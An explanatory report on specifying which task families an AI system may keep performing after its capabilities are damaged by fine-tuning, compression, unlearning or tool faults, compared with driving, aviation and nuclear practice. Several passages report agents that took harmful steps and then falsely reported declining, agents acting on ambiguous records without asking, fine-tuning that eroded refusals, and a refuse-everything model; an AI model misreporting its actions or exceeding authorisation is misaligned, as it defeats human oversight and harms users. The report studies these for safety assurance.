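# Specifying which tasks an AI system can still perform safely after its capabilities are damaged

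## What an operating envelope is and how damage changes it

Organisations use AI systems for many tasks at once, and these systems change after they are approved. A supplier retrains the model, an engineer compresses it to save money, a developer removes dangerous knowledge from it, or a tool it depends on stops working properly. Afterwards the system may do some tasks as well as before and others badly, often with no outward sign of which. Someone then has to decide which tasks it may keep doing. An operating envelope is a written list of those tasks, each with the conditions under which there is evidence that the system seldom does harm.

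In an invented example, a chemicals firm runs an assistant that answers staff questions about laboratory safety, summarises supply contracts, drafts queries for the stock database and books deliveries through a booking tool. The developer of the underlying model has just replaced it with a version from which it removed knowledge useful for making chemical weapons. The firm never wanted that knowledge, but it cannot be sure that the assistant can still tell staff which two waste solvents must never share a drum, or that its other abilities are intact.

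| Job in the invented example | Conditions | A failure that does harm | A failure that does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory-safety questions | English; trained staff; safety data sheets to hand | Wrong storage advice that a technician follows | "I don't know, see the data sheet" |
| Contract summaries | Text files under 40 pages; a buyer reads the summary | A missing liability clause that nobody notices | A summary with a warning that it is incomplete |
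| Database queries | Read-only access; an analyst runs the query | A query that runs and returns the wrong stock | A query that stops with an error |
| Delivery bookings | Working tool; current address book; no human review | Solvent on its way to the wrong site | A question about which site the user means |

The assistant is an AI system, which is more than a model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI model as a program that turns inputs into outputs, usually after learning from data, and an AI system as one or more models combined with other components, such as a user interface or a content filter. A language model stores what it has learned in a very large set of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and any change to them can change what the model does. When a language model can use tools, people usually call the combination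 an agent. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how software around the model, called the harness, turns the model's text into actions and feeds the results back to it, repeating the cycle until the task ends.

### The definition

A *task family* is a group of similar tasks that an evaluator can sample and score together. Summarizing supply contracts is a task family, but "office work" is too varied to be one. Its *conditions of use* are the conditions that must hold while the system does the task, including the language and type of input, the tools available, and whether a person checks the result. Engineers of automated driving use a similar concept, the operational design domain, which *A Framework for Responsible AI Systems* (2025) extends to AI systems in general. A *harmful failure* is a wrong output or action that causes harm if someone uses it. Refusals and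 errors that the user can see do not count.

With F for the task family, C for its conditions of use, U for the upper confidence bound on its rate of harmful failure and r for the rate that the people responsible will tolerate, the definition is short:

> F under C is inside the operating envelope if U(F, C) ≤ r.

The rate is a share of task instances, in this case the fraction of delivery requests staff would send in normal use that end in a harmful booking. Nobody can observe this rate directly, so an evaluator tests a sample and computes an upper confidence bound, a ceiling that the true rate should not exceed, at a stated confidence such as 95%. Using the bound rather than the raw score puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to keep the system running. The bound is still high after five faultless bookings, and it is 100% for a task family that nobody has tested, so an untested family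 starts outside the envelope.

People have to choose r, because testing cannot determine it. It should be lower when the possible harm is greater. The firm might accept one misleading contract summary in fifty if the buyer reads the contract anyway, but only a far lower rate of misleading advice on spills. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) gives a similar rule for single actions. An agent may take an action alone only if the action is sufficiently likely to meet every requirement for authorisation, and the required probability rises with the action's severity.

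Other papers use the word "envelope" for related ideas, and the differences matter once a system is damaged. Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, define an agent's operational envelope by the actions it may take, the subject areas it may reason in, the properties that must always hold, the regulations that bind it and its level of autonomy. Much of this is permission, which damage leaves unchanged even though there is no longer evidence that the agent can use it well. Tuan and Sanyal partly address this by tying their certificate to one version of the agent. The "competence envelope" of *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) is closer to an operating envelope. It is a region of measurable operating conditions in which a model's errors and the faithfulness of the explanations accompanying its predictions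 both stay within guaranteed limits, and the paper proposes that this region shrinks when several stresses act together. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes a safety envelope as a rule that rejects a task when the estimated probability of harm exceeds a threshold. That rule can be applied to each request separately, whereas an operating envelope specifies in advance whether a whole family of tasks is allowed. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a robotics survey, addresses damaged systems most directly. It argues that a degraded mode needs its own explicit capability boundary and should not be treated as normal operation at lower performance.

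The definition's claim covers one dated version of the whole system, including its instructions, settings, tools, automatic checks and human reviewers. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much can depend on the parts outside the weights. In the tests, 36 agents received requests such as cancelling a customer's flight, where the search displayed one matching reservation but reported that two existed. The agents went ahead in 54% of runs. Adding one line of instructions that limited action to what the user's words authorised reduced this to 9%, but also made agents hold back more when only one reservation matched. In a separate comparison on a single model, gpt-oss-120b, raising the reasoning setting from low to high reduced the rate to under 5%. The weights stayed the same throughout, but a firm that turned the setting back down to save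 money would, for this purpose, be running a different system.

For the same reason, the claim should include any human review. If a chemist reads every answer before anyone uses it, the relevant error rate is the rate of errors the chemist misses, and it holds only as long as the chemist keeps reviewing the answers.

The date matters because a claim can lapse without any visible failure. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power write safety cases, which are structured arguments with evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. These arguments rely on the tested configuration not changing. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that many AI applications depend on models that another company maintains and may update without notice. The chemicals firm uses such a model. It can record which version it tested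 and treat every other version as untested, provided its supplier tells it when the version changes.

Much of the evidence comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring rule. When the answers are free text, a second language model, called a judge, often grades them. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) describes such automatic grading as increasingly central because it scales and treats different models alike. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice from the American standards institute NIST, describes consistent practices as only beginning to emerge. A judge that reads only the final reply can miss what an agent did. In *AgentAbstain*, a test of whether agents abstain when they should, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found 115 runs in which the agent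 carried out a task it should have declined and then claimed to have declined it. Requiring the log of tool calls to agree with the judge's verdict screened out 98 of them.

### Where damage comes from

Damage means any loss of capability or safe behaviour relative to an earlier version, the reference model, whether or not anyone intended it.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, usually to make it better at a particular job. Compression makes a model cheaper to run, for instance by storing each weight with fewer digits or deleting weights that seem to matter little. Both may change behaviour that the operator wants to keep. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on only 100 harmless examples was enough to weaken a model's safety behaviour. Even when the researchers picked the examples whose training signal conflicted least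 with safety, the models complied with more than 52% of the harmful requests in a standard test. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) found that two small open models complied with more harmful requests after training on ordinary mathematics, sentiment and programming data. The effect is not universal. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) argues that safety training can last in agents that are later trained for helpfulness.

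In unlearning, a developer deliberately damages a trained model so that it no longer shows selected knowledge or abilities, without retraining it from scratch. The developer uses a *forget set*, which is data that represents what should be removed. Operators usually worry more about *collateral damage*, the loss of knowledge that the change was not meant to touch, than about the intended loss. In chemistry, harmful and useful knowledge overlap, since the fact that two substances react to give a toxic gas is useful both to a poisoner and to the person who labels the waste drums. One form of collateral damage is the *knowledge hole*, a valid and harmless question that the reference model answers well and the unlearned model answers badly. Unlearned knowledge can also come back after later training, which is called *relearning*. If the chemicals firm fine-tunes its new model on its own manuals,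 it may restore some of what the developer removed, and it will in any case have a version that nobody has tested.

The third source of damage does not change the model's weights. A tool may return incomplete results, the agent's memory (notes and documents that it stores between sessions) may go stale or vanish, or the serving software that runs the model may cut long inputs short, so that a contract summary covers only the first twenty pages and nobody sees why. A benchmark run on the model alone would give the same score as before. Zhao and colleagues were not studying faults, but one of their conditions looks just like a fault. In it, a search returned only the first of two matching records without saying that it had left one out. The newest models in the study, Claude Opus 5.5 and two versions of GPT-6, never acted on the displayed record when the search also reported the number of matches.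 When the search omitted that number, they acted in 93 to 100% of runs. Zhao and colleagues also prove that better models would not help. If everything the agent can look up is the same whether there is one match or two, it must act before asking its first question equally often in both cases. Only a better tool, or a policy of asking every time, removes the error. Engineers look for such weaknesses by *fault injection*, which means deliberately breaking a part and observing what the system does.

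### What can go missing separately

Damage can take away a system's competence, safe behaviour or failure signalling, and testing one of these gives little information about the other two. Competence is the ability to do the task correctly. Safe behaviour includes refusing harmful requests, staying within the assigned job and asking before an irreversible step. Failure signalling is the ability to let someone know that the system could not do the task or should not have tried.

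*Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (Hahm, Min and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest before-and-after evidence. The study trained models on harmless examples of web browsing and coding. After training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, completed 22.4% of ordinary web tasks, up from 2.4%. It also completed 61.9% of a separate set of harmful web tasks, up from 23.8%, and its refusals fell from 31.8% to 7.9%. An operator who looked only at the ordinary tasks would have considered the change an upgrade. Another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, refused harmful web tasks more often after training (12.7% against 3.2%) but still completed four times as many of them as before. Perhaps it had previously failed at many harmful tasks because it lacked the skill to complete them. If so, a low rate of harm before a change can depend on incompetence, and harm would increase as the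 model became more competent.

Liu and colleagues compared 17 undamaged models, so their results show how the abilities vary across systems and tasks rather than how damage affects them. They built 263 pairs of tasks that were alike except that one task in each pair had a missing detail, a broken tool or conflicting records that made it wrong to proceed. On average, the models passed 80.6% of the tasks they should have done and 59.1% of those they should have declined. Passing one task in a pair had almost no relation to passing the other (the average correlation within a model was −0.10). Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 tied for first place, but Gemini passed 90.5% of the tasks it should have done and 65.4% of those it should have declined, while Claude passed 76.5% and 79.0%.

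The same experiment measures whether the agent acts safely separately from whether it reports its actions accurately. In 17.8% of the runs where it should have declined, the agent avoided the harmful step but did not tell the user, which leaves a user waiting for a delivery that nobody booked. In 2.6%, it took the harmful step and reported that it had not. Though rarer, these false reports defeat any human review that relies on the agent's own account. The percentages will become outdated sooner than the distinction between acting safely and reporting accurately, because stronger models have appeared since and each model attempted each task only once.

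Separate abilities can still be connected. *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (2025) traces refusal and hallucination (producing false statements) to partly overlapping components in the models it examined, and argues that training to suppress hallucination can weaken refusal. Damage to one ability is therefore a reason to test the others, though it does not predict how well they still work.

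### Hard cases for the definition

A model that refuses everything never fails harmfully, so every task family with enough test cases falls inside its envelope, even though the model completes no tasks. Hahm and colleagues produced a mild version of this by forcing a fine-tuned Llama agent to begin every response with "I can't". The agent then refused every harmful web task, but its success on ordinary web tasks fell from 22.4% to 10.3%. Because the envelope measures only harm, it needs a companion figure for *residual competence*, what the damaged system can still do reliably. Without that figure, the envelope is of little use to the person deciding which jobs the system should keep. *AgentAbstain* scores tasks in pairs and gives credit only if the agent gets both halves right, so an agent that always refuses or always acts scores zero. In physical systems, stopping can itself be dangerous,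 as *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* notes, if a robot is carrying a load or keeping its balance. For such tasks, the evaluator has to count a refusal at the wrong moment as a harmful failure.

A second problem case is a model that is right on average but wrong about one narrow topic. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* describes six imaginary self-driving systems that all score 62.5%. One fails more as roads get more winding, another as fog thickens, and two fail in no pattern that a simple rule would catch. In the chemicals firm, suppose that one safety question in a hundred concerns solvents that form explosive peroxides in storage, and that the unlearned model gets all of those dangerously wrong and everything else right. Its rate of harmful failure is 1%, so if the firm tolerates 2%, a large enough test will put laboratory-safety questions inside the envelope, even though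 a technician who handles ether all day will get dangerous advice every time they ask about storing it.

Tuan and Sanyal describe a real case, in which an agent screened new customers at a Vietnamese bank during a trial that ran alongside the bank's normal process. It handled 27 cases correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list, because a rule for converting names dropped the Vietnamese accents. The remedy is to split the task family where the damage is likely to be uneven, which after unlearning means the topics nearest the forget set. However, each smaller family needs its own test sample, and nobody can split finely enough to catch every gap.

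The last case is a model that remains competent but no longer asks before it acts. Suppose the chemicals firm has two sites called North Depot. A user asks for a drum of solvent to go to North Depot, the booking tool shows one address and mentions a second, and the assistant books the first. The definition covers this case, since a drum sent to the wrong site is a harmful failure and counts towards the rate. But if the evaluator tests only bookings with one possible address, an assistant that never asks will score as well as one that asks when it should. The test therefore has to include requests where the right response is a question.

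A system that fails such a test may still be able to keep the task if its tools are changed. Zhao and colleagues added to a retail benchmark a second customer with the same name and postal code as the first. When the lookup returned the wrong customer first, earlier agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations. The researchers then made the lookup require the customer's street and return an account only if the street matched. For truthful customers who knew their street, task completion stayed close to its level with one customer. The chemicals firm could do the same with site codes, then retest delivery bookings under this new condition of use without changing the model.

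## How driving, aviation and nuclear engineering restrict a damaged system

Retesting every task after every change is slow. Engineers of vehicles and industrial plants can sometimes avoid it because they know what each part does and can work out which operations to give up when a part breaks. This method is particularly explicit in automated driving, where it rests on four premises. The premises hold fairly well for a vehicle with a failed sensor but mostly fail for a language model that has lost some of its knowledge.

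### The operational design domain

A vehicle's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which its designers intend it to drive itself. The definition in SAE J3016, the standard for levels of driving automation, covers surroundings, geography, time of day and features of the road and traffic. *Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring* (Nolte, Jatzkowski and colleagues, 2020) explains that designers need such a limit because public roads are an open world, where nobody can list every event that a car must handle. A domain narrows the possibilities through stated assumptions. For a motorway, for instance, designers may assume that there are no cyclists. A smaller domain lowers the risk but cannot remove it, because a cyclist may still turn up on the motorway.

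The concept also works away from roads. *From Self-Adaptation to Self-Evolution Leveraging the Operational Design Domain* (2023) defines it for any computing system as a set of pairs (u, c), where u is the service that the system provides and c is the context in which it provides it. A system that can run in several configurations covers everything that at least one of them covers:

> ODD(system) = ODD(configuration 1) ∪ ODD(configuration 2) ∪ …

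When a fault rules out one configuration, the system therefore loses only the pairs that no other configuration covers. Depending on how much the configurations overlap, it may lose nearly all its pairs or none.

An operating envelope differs from an operational design domain because it records what the evidence supports rather than what the designers intended. Work on ships comes closer to an operating envelope. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) describes a proposal by Rødseth and colleagues for an operational envelope that also includes the abilities of the human operators and the available fallbacks.

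### How a vehicle can shrink its own domain

*An Automated Vehicle Safety Concept Based on Runtime Restriction* (Colwell, Phan and colleagues, 2018) proposed that when something breaks, a vehicle should reduce its domain while driving to a subset of the original, called the *restricted operational domain*. In Nolte and colleagues' summary of the design, a supervision layer runs beside the software that drives the car. Health monitors report the state of the parts, and a manager computes which restrictions now apply. Another monitor checks whether the vehicle is operating within specification. A supervisor then selects the mode of operation, such as an emergency manoeuvre.

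A hypothetical shuttle bus on a hospital site has a camera and a lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. Its domain is the site's roads in dry weather, day and night, at up to 50 km/h. The lidar stops sending data, and a health monitor reports the fault.

The manager has to turn "no lidar" into a list of permitted conditions. One sensible rule is that the shuttle must be able to stop within the distance at which it reliably detects a person. With speed v, reaction time t and braking deceleration a, the stopping distance is

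> d = vt + v²/(2a).

If the shuttle reacts in one second and brakes at 4 m/s², it needs 38 metres to stop from 50 km/h and 17 metres from 30 km/h. The manager compares these distances with detection ranges that the manufacturer measured beforehand.

| Working sensors | Light | Reliable detection range (invented) | 50 km/h | 30 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar and camera | Day | 80 m | Allowed | Allowed |
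| Lidar and camera | Night | 80 m | Allowed | Allowed |
| Camera only | Day | 25 m | Not allowed | Allowed |
| Camera only | Night | 12 m | Not allowed | Not allowed |

The restricted domain therefore allows only daytime driving, at up to 30 km/h. Driving at walking pace at night might also be safe, but the manufacturer in this example never tested it, so the domain excludes it.

The domain monitor then compares current conditions with the new limits, so the limits must refer to something the vehicle can measure. A minimum light level works better than "daytime" because a tunnel at noon may be as dark as the road at midnight. Based on this comparison, the supervisor slows the shuttle to 30 km/h and lets it continue if the lidar fails at noon. If the lidar fails at midnight, the shuttle is immediately outside its restricted domain and has to stop.

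The manager's step is the difficult one, because the importance of a broken part depends on what the vehicle is about to do. *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems* makes this point about a shuttle with a failed front lidar. An analyst can judge the danger only with full knowledge of the shuttle's tasks, its surroundings and the situations that may arise. Nolte and colleagues give the example of a car that cannot see behind itself. It loses little when it drives straight across a junction, because it can still see every arm of the junction and the cyclist beside it, but it should not change lanes. They express this as an intersection of two sets:

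> permitted actions = actions that the surroundings allow ∩ actions that the vehicle's remaining capabilities allow.

Ferreira and Fallahi (2026), in *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture*, show what the calculation might look like in detail. They wanted to find out which hardware a manufacturer could move or merge to save money, but their safety check also fits the manager's problem. A matrix records which capabilities each driving condition requires. Each fault has a policy that says whether the vehicle should then drive normally, continue in a degraded way or only carry out a manoeuvre to reach a stop. For a driving condition o, a capability c and a fault f, the retained capability is that of the weakest layer it needs, such as sensing, computing or power, and it has to reach a threshold Θ:

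> min over required layers of φ(o, c, f, layer) ≥ Θ(o, c, f)

Another check applies the threshold to each direction around the vehicle, because a car with many working sensors can still be blind on one side. Cost savings cannot offset a failed check. Ferreira and Fallahi ran the method on an artificial vehicle with illustrative thresholds, so the example shows how the method works but provides no evidence about any real car. A manufacturer would have to obtain the thresholds from tests and simulations.

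Monitoring the domain is also difficult. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) treats the domain as a logical formula and the vehicle as inside it when the measured conditions make the formula true. It leaves restricted domains for later work and notes that methods for measuring the conditions remain largely unstandardised. A broken sensor can impair the monitor as well as the vehicle if both rely on it. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) uses one monitor to detect incorrect behaviour and another to detect scenes that the developers did not encounter in development and testing. An AI operator faces both problems, since a model may do a familiar task badly or receive a request unlike any in the tests.

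Engineers also disagree about how the result should reach the driving software. Some designs only switch between a normal and a degraded mode. *A Prototypical Expert-Driven Approach Towards Capability-Based Monitoring of Automated Driving Systems* (2024) instead feeds the state of the vehicle's capabilities directly into the component that chooses its behaviour, so that the vehicle attempts only manoeuvres it can still perform. Nolte and colleagues want to combine this with a separate fallback layer, because choosing a different manoeuvre can take seconds and a critical fault may leave less time.

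The evidence for the whole scheme is less developed than its design. Colwell's University of Waterloo thesis, *Runtime Restriction of the Operational Design Domain*, reports a proof of concept, which shows that engineers can build and connect the components but does not establish how often the manager would choose the right restrictions on the road.

### When stopping is dangerous

If no permitted operation remains, the vehicle has to end the trip. SAE J3016 calls the goal a *minimal risk condition*, a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. The vehicle reaches it through a minimal risk manoeuvre. In the taxonomy that Brettin and colleagues follow, a safe state is one without unreasonable risk, and a vehicle in a minimal risk condition can fall short of that, as a car stopped in the fast lane after dark probably would.

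Several of the same researchers had earlier simulated a remotely driven car that lost its radio link on an urban road and braked in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. They varied the braking force and the following vehicle's reaction time, and concluded that straight-line braking was unsafe under their assumptions.

Brettin and colleagues propose allowing remote driving only where a dedicated on-board system can still carry out an adequate minimal risk manoeuvre, however good the connection usually is. Suppose that an automated car cannot handle a construction site and a remote driver takes over. If the link then fails, the remote driver can no longer steer, and the automated system is already outside its domain, so nothing on board can be relied on to stop the car safely.

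This rule applies well to AI agents, whose fallback is usually to stop and tell a person. The assistant at the chemicals firm might cancel a delivery to rebook it, then stop before making the new booking, leaving a laboratory without solvent. Following Brettin and colleagues, the firm would let the assistant change bookings only if another component could restore the old booking or alert a member of staff. A test of the assistant's accuracy would not show whether such a component exists.

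### Rules written before the fault

Airlines and nuclear operators settle many of these questions before anything breaks. An airline's minimum equipment list specifies which items may be out of order when an aircraft departs, and under what conditions. A nuclear plant's limiting conditions for operation specify what must be working, and within what limits, for the plant to continue normal operation. In both cases, specialists make the manager's decisions in advance and staff look them up. An operating envelope is a similar document that covers task families instead of flights.

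A lookup table helps only with faults that its designers foresaw. Damage in the air can change an aircraft's flight envelope, the range of speeds, heights and manoeuvres it can sustain, in ways that no table lists, so someone has to estimate what the aircraft can still do. Nolte and colleagues quote a NASA definition of a self-aware aircraft as one that knows its internal state, assesses its present capabilities and projects them into the future. They also cite a proposal by Koopman and colleagues that automated cars should occasionally perform special manoeuvres to find out what they can still do. Someone responsible for a language model after unlearning has much the same problem as the damaged aircraft's crew, and has to probe the model because no table lists the damage.

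### Two attempts to carry the idea to AI

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023), written for the security firm Trail of Bits, proposes starting every risk assessment of an AI system from an operational design domain. It draws on aviation, where authorities certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements rather than a "generic" vehicle for every purpose. Khlaaf would assess each intended use separately, because a general-purpose model has so many possible uses, and therefore so many risks, that assessing it as a whole is intractable.

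The proposed description of a use has five headings, which cover the field of application, the people involved, the routes by which harm can arise (training data or a user interface, for example), protected characteristics such as age and disability, and assets such as data and computers. Assessors look for hazards under every heading and rate each one by its probability and severity. The chemicals firm would need separate assessments for contract summaries and safety advice, as an operating envelope also requires. However, none of the headings covers which abilities the system has kept after a change. The firm could give the same description before and after unlearning, and only new test results would change the probability ratings.

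The other attempt, from nuclear regulation, is *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the consultancy Adelard wrote for the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation. It examines how operators could justify using AI on nuclear sites. Under UK practice, a computer-based system needs evidence of excellent work at every stage of its production and an independent assessment that it is fit for its purpose. Adelard finds both hard to provide for a trained model. There is seldom a complete specification to check the model against, because anyone who could state the correct behaviour for every input could probably write an ordinary program instead. Independent testers often have to treat the model as a black box, and its outputs can vary so erratically that a correct answer to one input is little evidence that it will answer similar inputs correctly.

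Adelard concludes that operators are very unlikely to gain enough confidence in the AI component itself and should instead justify the wider system, including its human operators and other controls. It also distinguishes four levels of autonomy: providing information, giving advice, limited control and full autonomy. It recommends trying out assurance methods on the levels up to limited control before tackling full autonomy. These levels would be useful conditions of use in an operating envelope, since a damaged model might still be allowed to provide information after losing permission to act on its own.

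### The four premises

Colwell and colleagues' manager can derive a restricted domain if engineers know the system's parts, can detect when a part fails, can describe the domain in terms that the system can measure, and know which functions each part supports. All four conditions are difficult to meet for a general-purpose language model, some more than others.

The shuttle has a parts list, and so does much of an AI system, including its search tool, stored notes and input filter. The engineering approach suits faults in these components. The weights are different because no designer assigned a job to each portion of them. Khlaaf explains that a model's design determines how it learns, but what it learns comes from the data. When a developer makes a model unlearn some chemistry, nobody can therefore identify which part is damaged.

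**Detectable faults.** A failed lidar stops sending data, but a model that has lost a fact may go on answering fluently. Adelard adds that the requirements for AI components are often too general to define clearly what counts as a failure. A health monitor would then have nothing definite to look for. Operators have one advantage over the driver of a car with a hidden fault, because fine-tuning, compression and unlearning are deliberate and somebody knows when they happened. The firm can treat a new version number as a warning of possible damage, although the number doesn't show what broke.

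The firm also cannot use the reliability figures that engineers use for hardware. Khlaaf points out that hardware components fail at random, at rates engineers can measure, while software fails systematically, because of its design. A gap left by unlearning is also systematic. A second copy of the model would have the same gap, so the duplication that protects a car against a failed sensor would not help.

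Restricting a damaged system to a safe domain requires a description of that domain. A vehicle can measure its speed and the available light, but when a model is asked a question in ordinary language, the relevant condition may lie in the question's meaning. For example, if a technician asks about an old bottle of ether, recognising that the question concerns explosive peroxides takes some chemistry, and this may be exactly the chemistry that the model has lost. Describing the domain also requires a list of tasks, which a general assistant does not have.

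According to a best-practice document from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), no third party can determine a vehicle's complete domain by testing, so manufacturers have to describe it. The chemicals firm is in the same position as such a third party, because its model comes from a supplier. *Learning Monitorable Operational Design Domains for Assured Autonomy* offers a partial alternative, in which a monitor learns from observations to predict when a black-box system is about to leave its domain. If the system is later damaged, the learned boundary still describes the undamaged system, and the monitor needs new training data before anyone can rely on it.

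**A known link from fault to lost function.** The analogy breaks down most completely here. The shuttle's manager could work out the speed limit from the lidar fault, using detection range and braking distance. For models, Adelard considers it infeasible to predict a modification's effect in all but the simplest cases, and warns that a correction aimed at one error affects the model's behaviour on every input. The firm therefore cannot work out which safety answers have changed from the contents of the forget set.

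In driving, a restricted operational domain is a subset of the original domain, and the shuttle does not gain new manoeuvres when its lidar fails. The firm cannot assume that its system's new operating envelope lies inside the old one, because further training can add abilities as well as remove them, as it did for the web agents that Hahm and colleagues fine-tuned. After such a change, an evaluator has to look for new dangers as well as lost skills.

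### Restricting the product around the model

A defender of the engineering approach can reply that the firm could build a restricted product on a general-purpose model. It could replace the open chat window with four forms, one for each job. The booking form would accept only a site code from a list, an item number and a quantity, and the contract form would accept only English text files of under 40 pages. Ordinary software can check these conditions exactly, so the firm could again describe most of the domain.

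Some faults also become detectable, because a simple program can compare each booking with the completed form and block any that differ. How a fault could cause harm becomes clearer, although how it leads to lost knowledge remains unknown. With read-only access, for example, no query can alter the stock records, whatever has happened to the weights. A query can still return the wrong figures, so the conditions of use must still require an analyst.

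This reply works to the extent that the firm can specify the job. But once a form contains the site code, the item and the quantity, an ordinary program could make the booking, which is Adelard's point about complete specifications. The model is most valuable where requests are too varied for a form, which is also where the restrictions give the least protection.

Laboratory-safety questions are the hardest of the four jobs to restrict in this way. The firm could let staff choose a substance from a list and have the assistant quote the relevant passage of the safety data sheet, so that it gives information rather than advice. A program could confirm that the quotation is exact, but could not easily check that it includes the line about storage, and Adelard warns that people can find missing information much harder to notice than false information. A human reviewer helps only if they have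 the time and knowledge to spot the omission, and firms often introduce AI to manage with less experienced staff. The firm could therefore justify the booking form largely with its checks, but for safety answers it would need new test results after every change to the model.

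## Listing the tasks of a system that has no fixed task list

The chemicals firm can name four jobs because it set up its assistant to do them. A firm that gives its staff an open chat window has no such list, because staff will try the assistant on whatever they are working on. An evaluator therefore has to list the tasks before retesting the assistant after a change. Any task family missing from the list stays untested, and so outside the operating envelope.

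An evaluator can take tasks from a survey of what people do at work or from records of user requests, or have another model generate them. Researchers developed these methods for other purposes, mainly to measure AI's effect on jobs and to look for surprising abilities in new models.

### Occupational inventories

O*NET, a US Department of Labor database, breaks occupations down into nearly 20,000 task statements. In *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) used these statements to sort a million conversations between individual users and Claude, Anthropic's language model. Because there were so many statements, they first arranged them in a tree. Claude then classified each conversation by working down from a broad branch to a single task.

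An inventory is useful to an evaluator mainly because it includes tasks users have not yet brought to the assistant. Handa and colleagues found conversations about physical therapists' research and patient education tasks, but none about instructing patients in home care. A chat assistant could easily receive such a request tomorrow. The chemicals firm could start from the task statements for laboratory technicians, buyers and warehouse clerks, cross out those that require physical work, and ask its staff about the rest.

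The main gap in O*NET is new uses. Handa and colleagues point out that it is static, so it cannot include tasks that AI creates. It also reflects the American economy, and its task statements are often so general that several fit the same conversation. The labels don't distinguish easy tasks from hard ones, so a request for basic omelette instructions counts towards a cook's work just as a professional's question would. Later work on the cognitive demands of workplace tasks may reduce this weakness.

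### Usage logs

Developers can build a task list from logs of actual requests, without deciding the categories beforehand. Anthropic's tool for this is Clio (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). A model first notes features of each conversation, such as its topic and language. The software converts the topic into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar texts, and a standard clustering algorithm groups conversations with similar embeddings. A model then writes a title and summary for each group. Finally, Clio arranges the groups in a hierarchy, from a few dozen broad patterns to thousands of narrow ones.

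Clio identified the right broad category for 94% of 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, compared with 5% for random guessing. Processing 100,000 conversations cost $48.81. Analysts can also colour the clusters by the share of refusals. After a change to the model, a sudden rise in one cluster would show which kind of task the new version refuses more often, but refusal rates would not reveal a cluster of fluent wrong answers.

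Clio discards small clusters to protect privacy, so rare uses disappear. Handa and colleagues counted a task only if it occurred in at least 15 conversations from at least five accounts. In a sample of a million conversations, the 15-conversation minimum would usually exclude any task that occurs in fewer than about one in 67,000. The chemicals firm could set a lower threshold for its own logs, but a summary of three conversations might identify the employee who had them.

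The sampling period also affects which tasks appear in a log. Until 2026, Anthropic's Economic Index, the series of reports that began with Handa and colleagues' study, relied on samples covering about a week. For the June 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) sampled continuously and found that conversations about tax were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the American filing deadline, as on an average day in May, and that they fell sharply on 16 April. The chemicals firm's annual stocktake could produce a similar peak, which would hardly appear in a log from any other month.

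A common task may not be an important one. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* reports on a study of 207,049 sessions in which researchers used Claude. Data analysis was the most common use, at 33.7% of sessions, but the scientists surveyed ranked ideation and data gathering as more important to research results. An evaluator who tested only the most frequent tasks could miss those whose failure would harm users most. Logs are little help in finding these tasks because, as Handa and colleagues note, they do not record what users do with an answer.

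In the March edition of the Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) reported that almost all the tasks in its February sample had appeared in earlier samples. The share of jobs in which Claude had performed at least a quarter of the tasks had barely moved from 49%. These results made Anthropic's list look nearly complete, but they are weaker evidence than they seem that users had stopped finding new things to do. The counts use O*NET's fixed task statements, so a new kind of request gets the label of the nearest existing one. The results therefore show only that few unused labels were coming into use.

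The same familiar label can also cover very different conditions of use. In the June data, the median chat that produced a blog post or article had 13 rounds of exchange, while the median session that produced one in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had a single human prompt. The chat user therefore had many chances to correct a mistake.

Logs made before a model changes may not reflect the mix of tasks people give it afterwards, because people choose tasks to suit the model. Handa and colleagues found relatively more creative and educational work on Claude 3 Opus and more coding on the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If the chemicals firm's new model becomes worse at database queries, analysts may stop using it for queries and try it on a task nobody has tested.

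### Letting a model invent the tasks

Neither a log nor a list of existing jobs can include a use that nobody has thought of yet. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, try to find such uses by having one model, the scientist, invent tasks for another, the subject. The two can be the same model. The algorithm, known as ACD, repeats a loop:

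1. **Archive.** The software keeps a store of task families, which starts with trivial ones such as repeating a greeting. In each round it shows the scientist a selection of them.
2. **Proposal.** The scientist writes a new family as a short program containing two tasks, instructions for the subject and a scoring rule. It can revise the program up to five times after seeing any errors and the subject's results, and make the tasks harder or easier.
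3. **Novelty filter.** The software uses embeddings to find the five most similar families in the archive. A model then decides whether the proposal is "interestingly new" compared with them.
4. **Test.** The subject reasons step by step and gives an answer. Ordinary code scores it if there is a single correct answer, and otherwise a language model acts as judge. The test uses five attempts and a pass mark of 60%.
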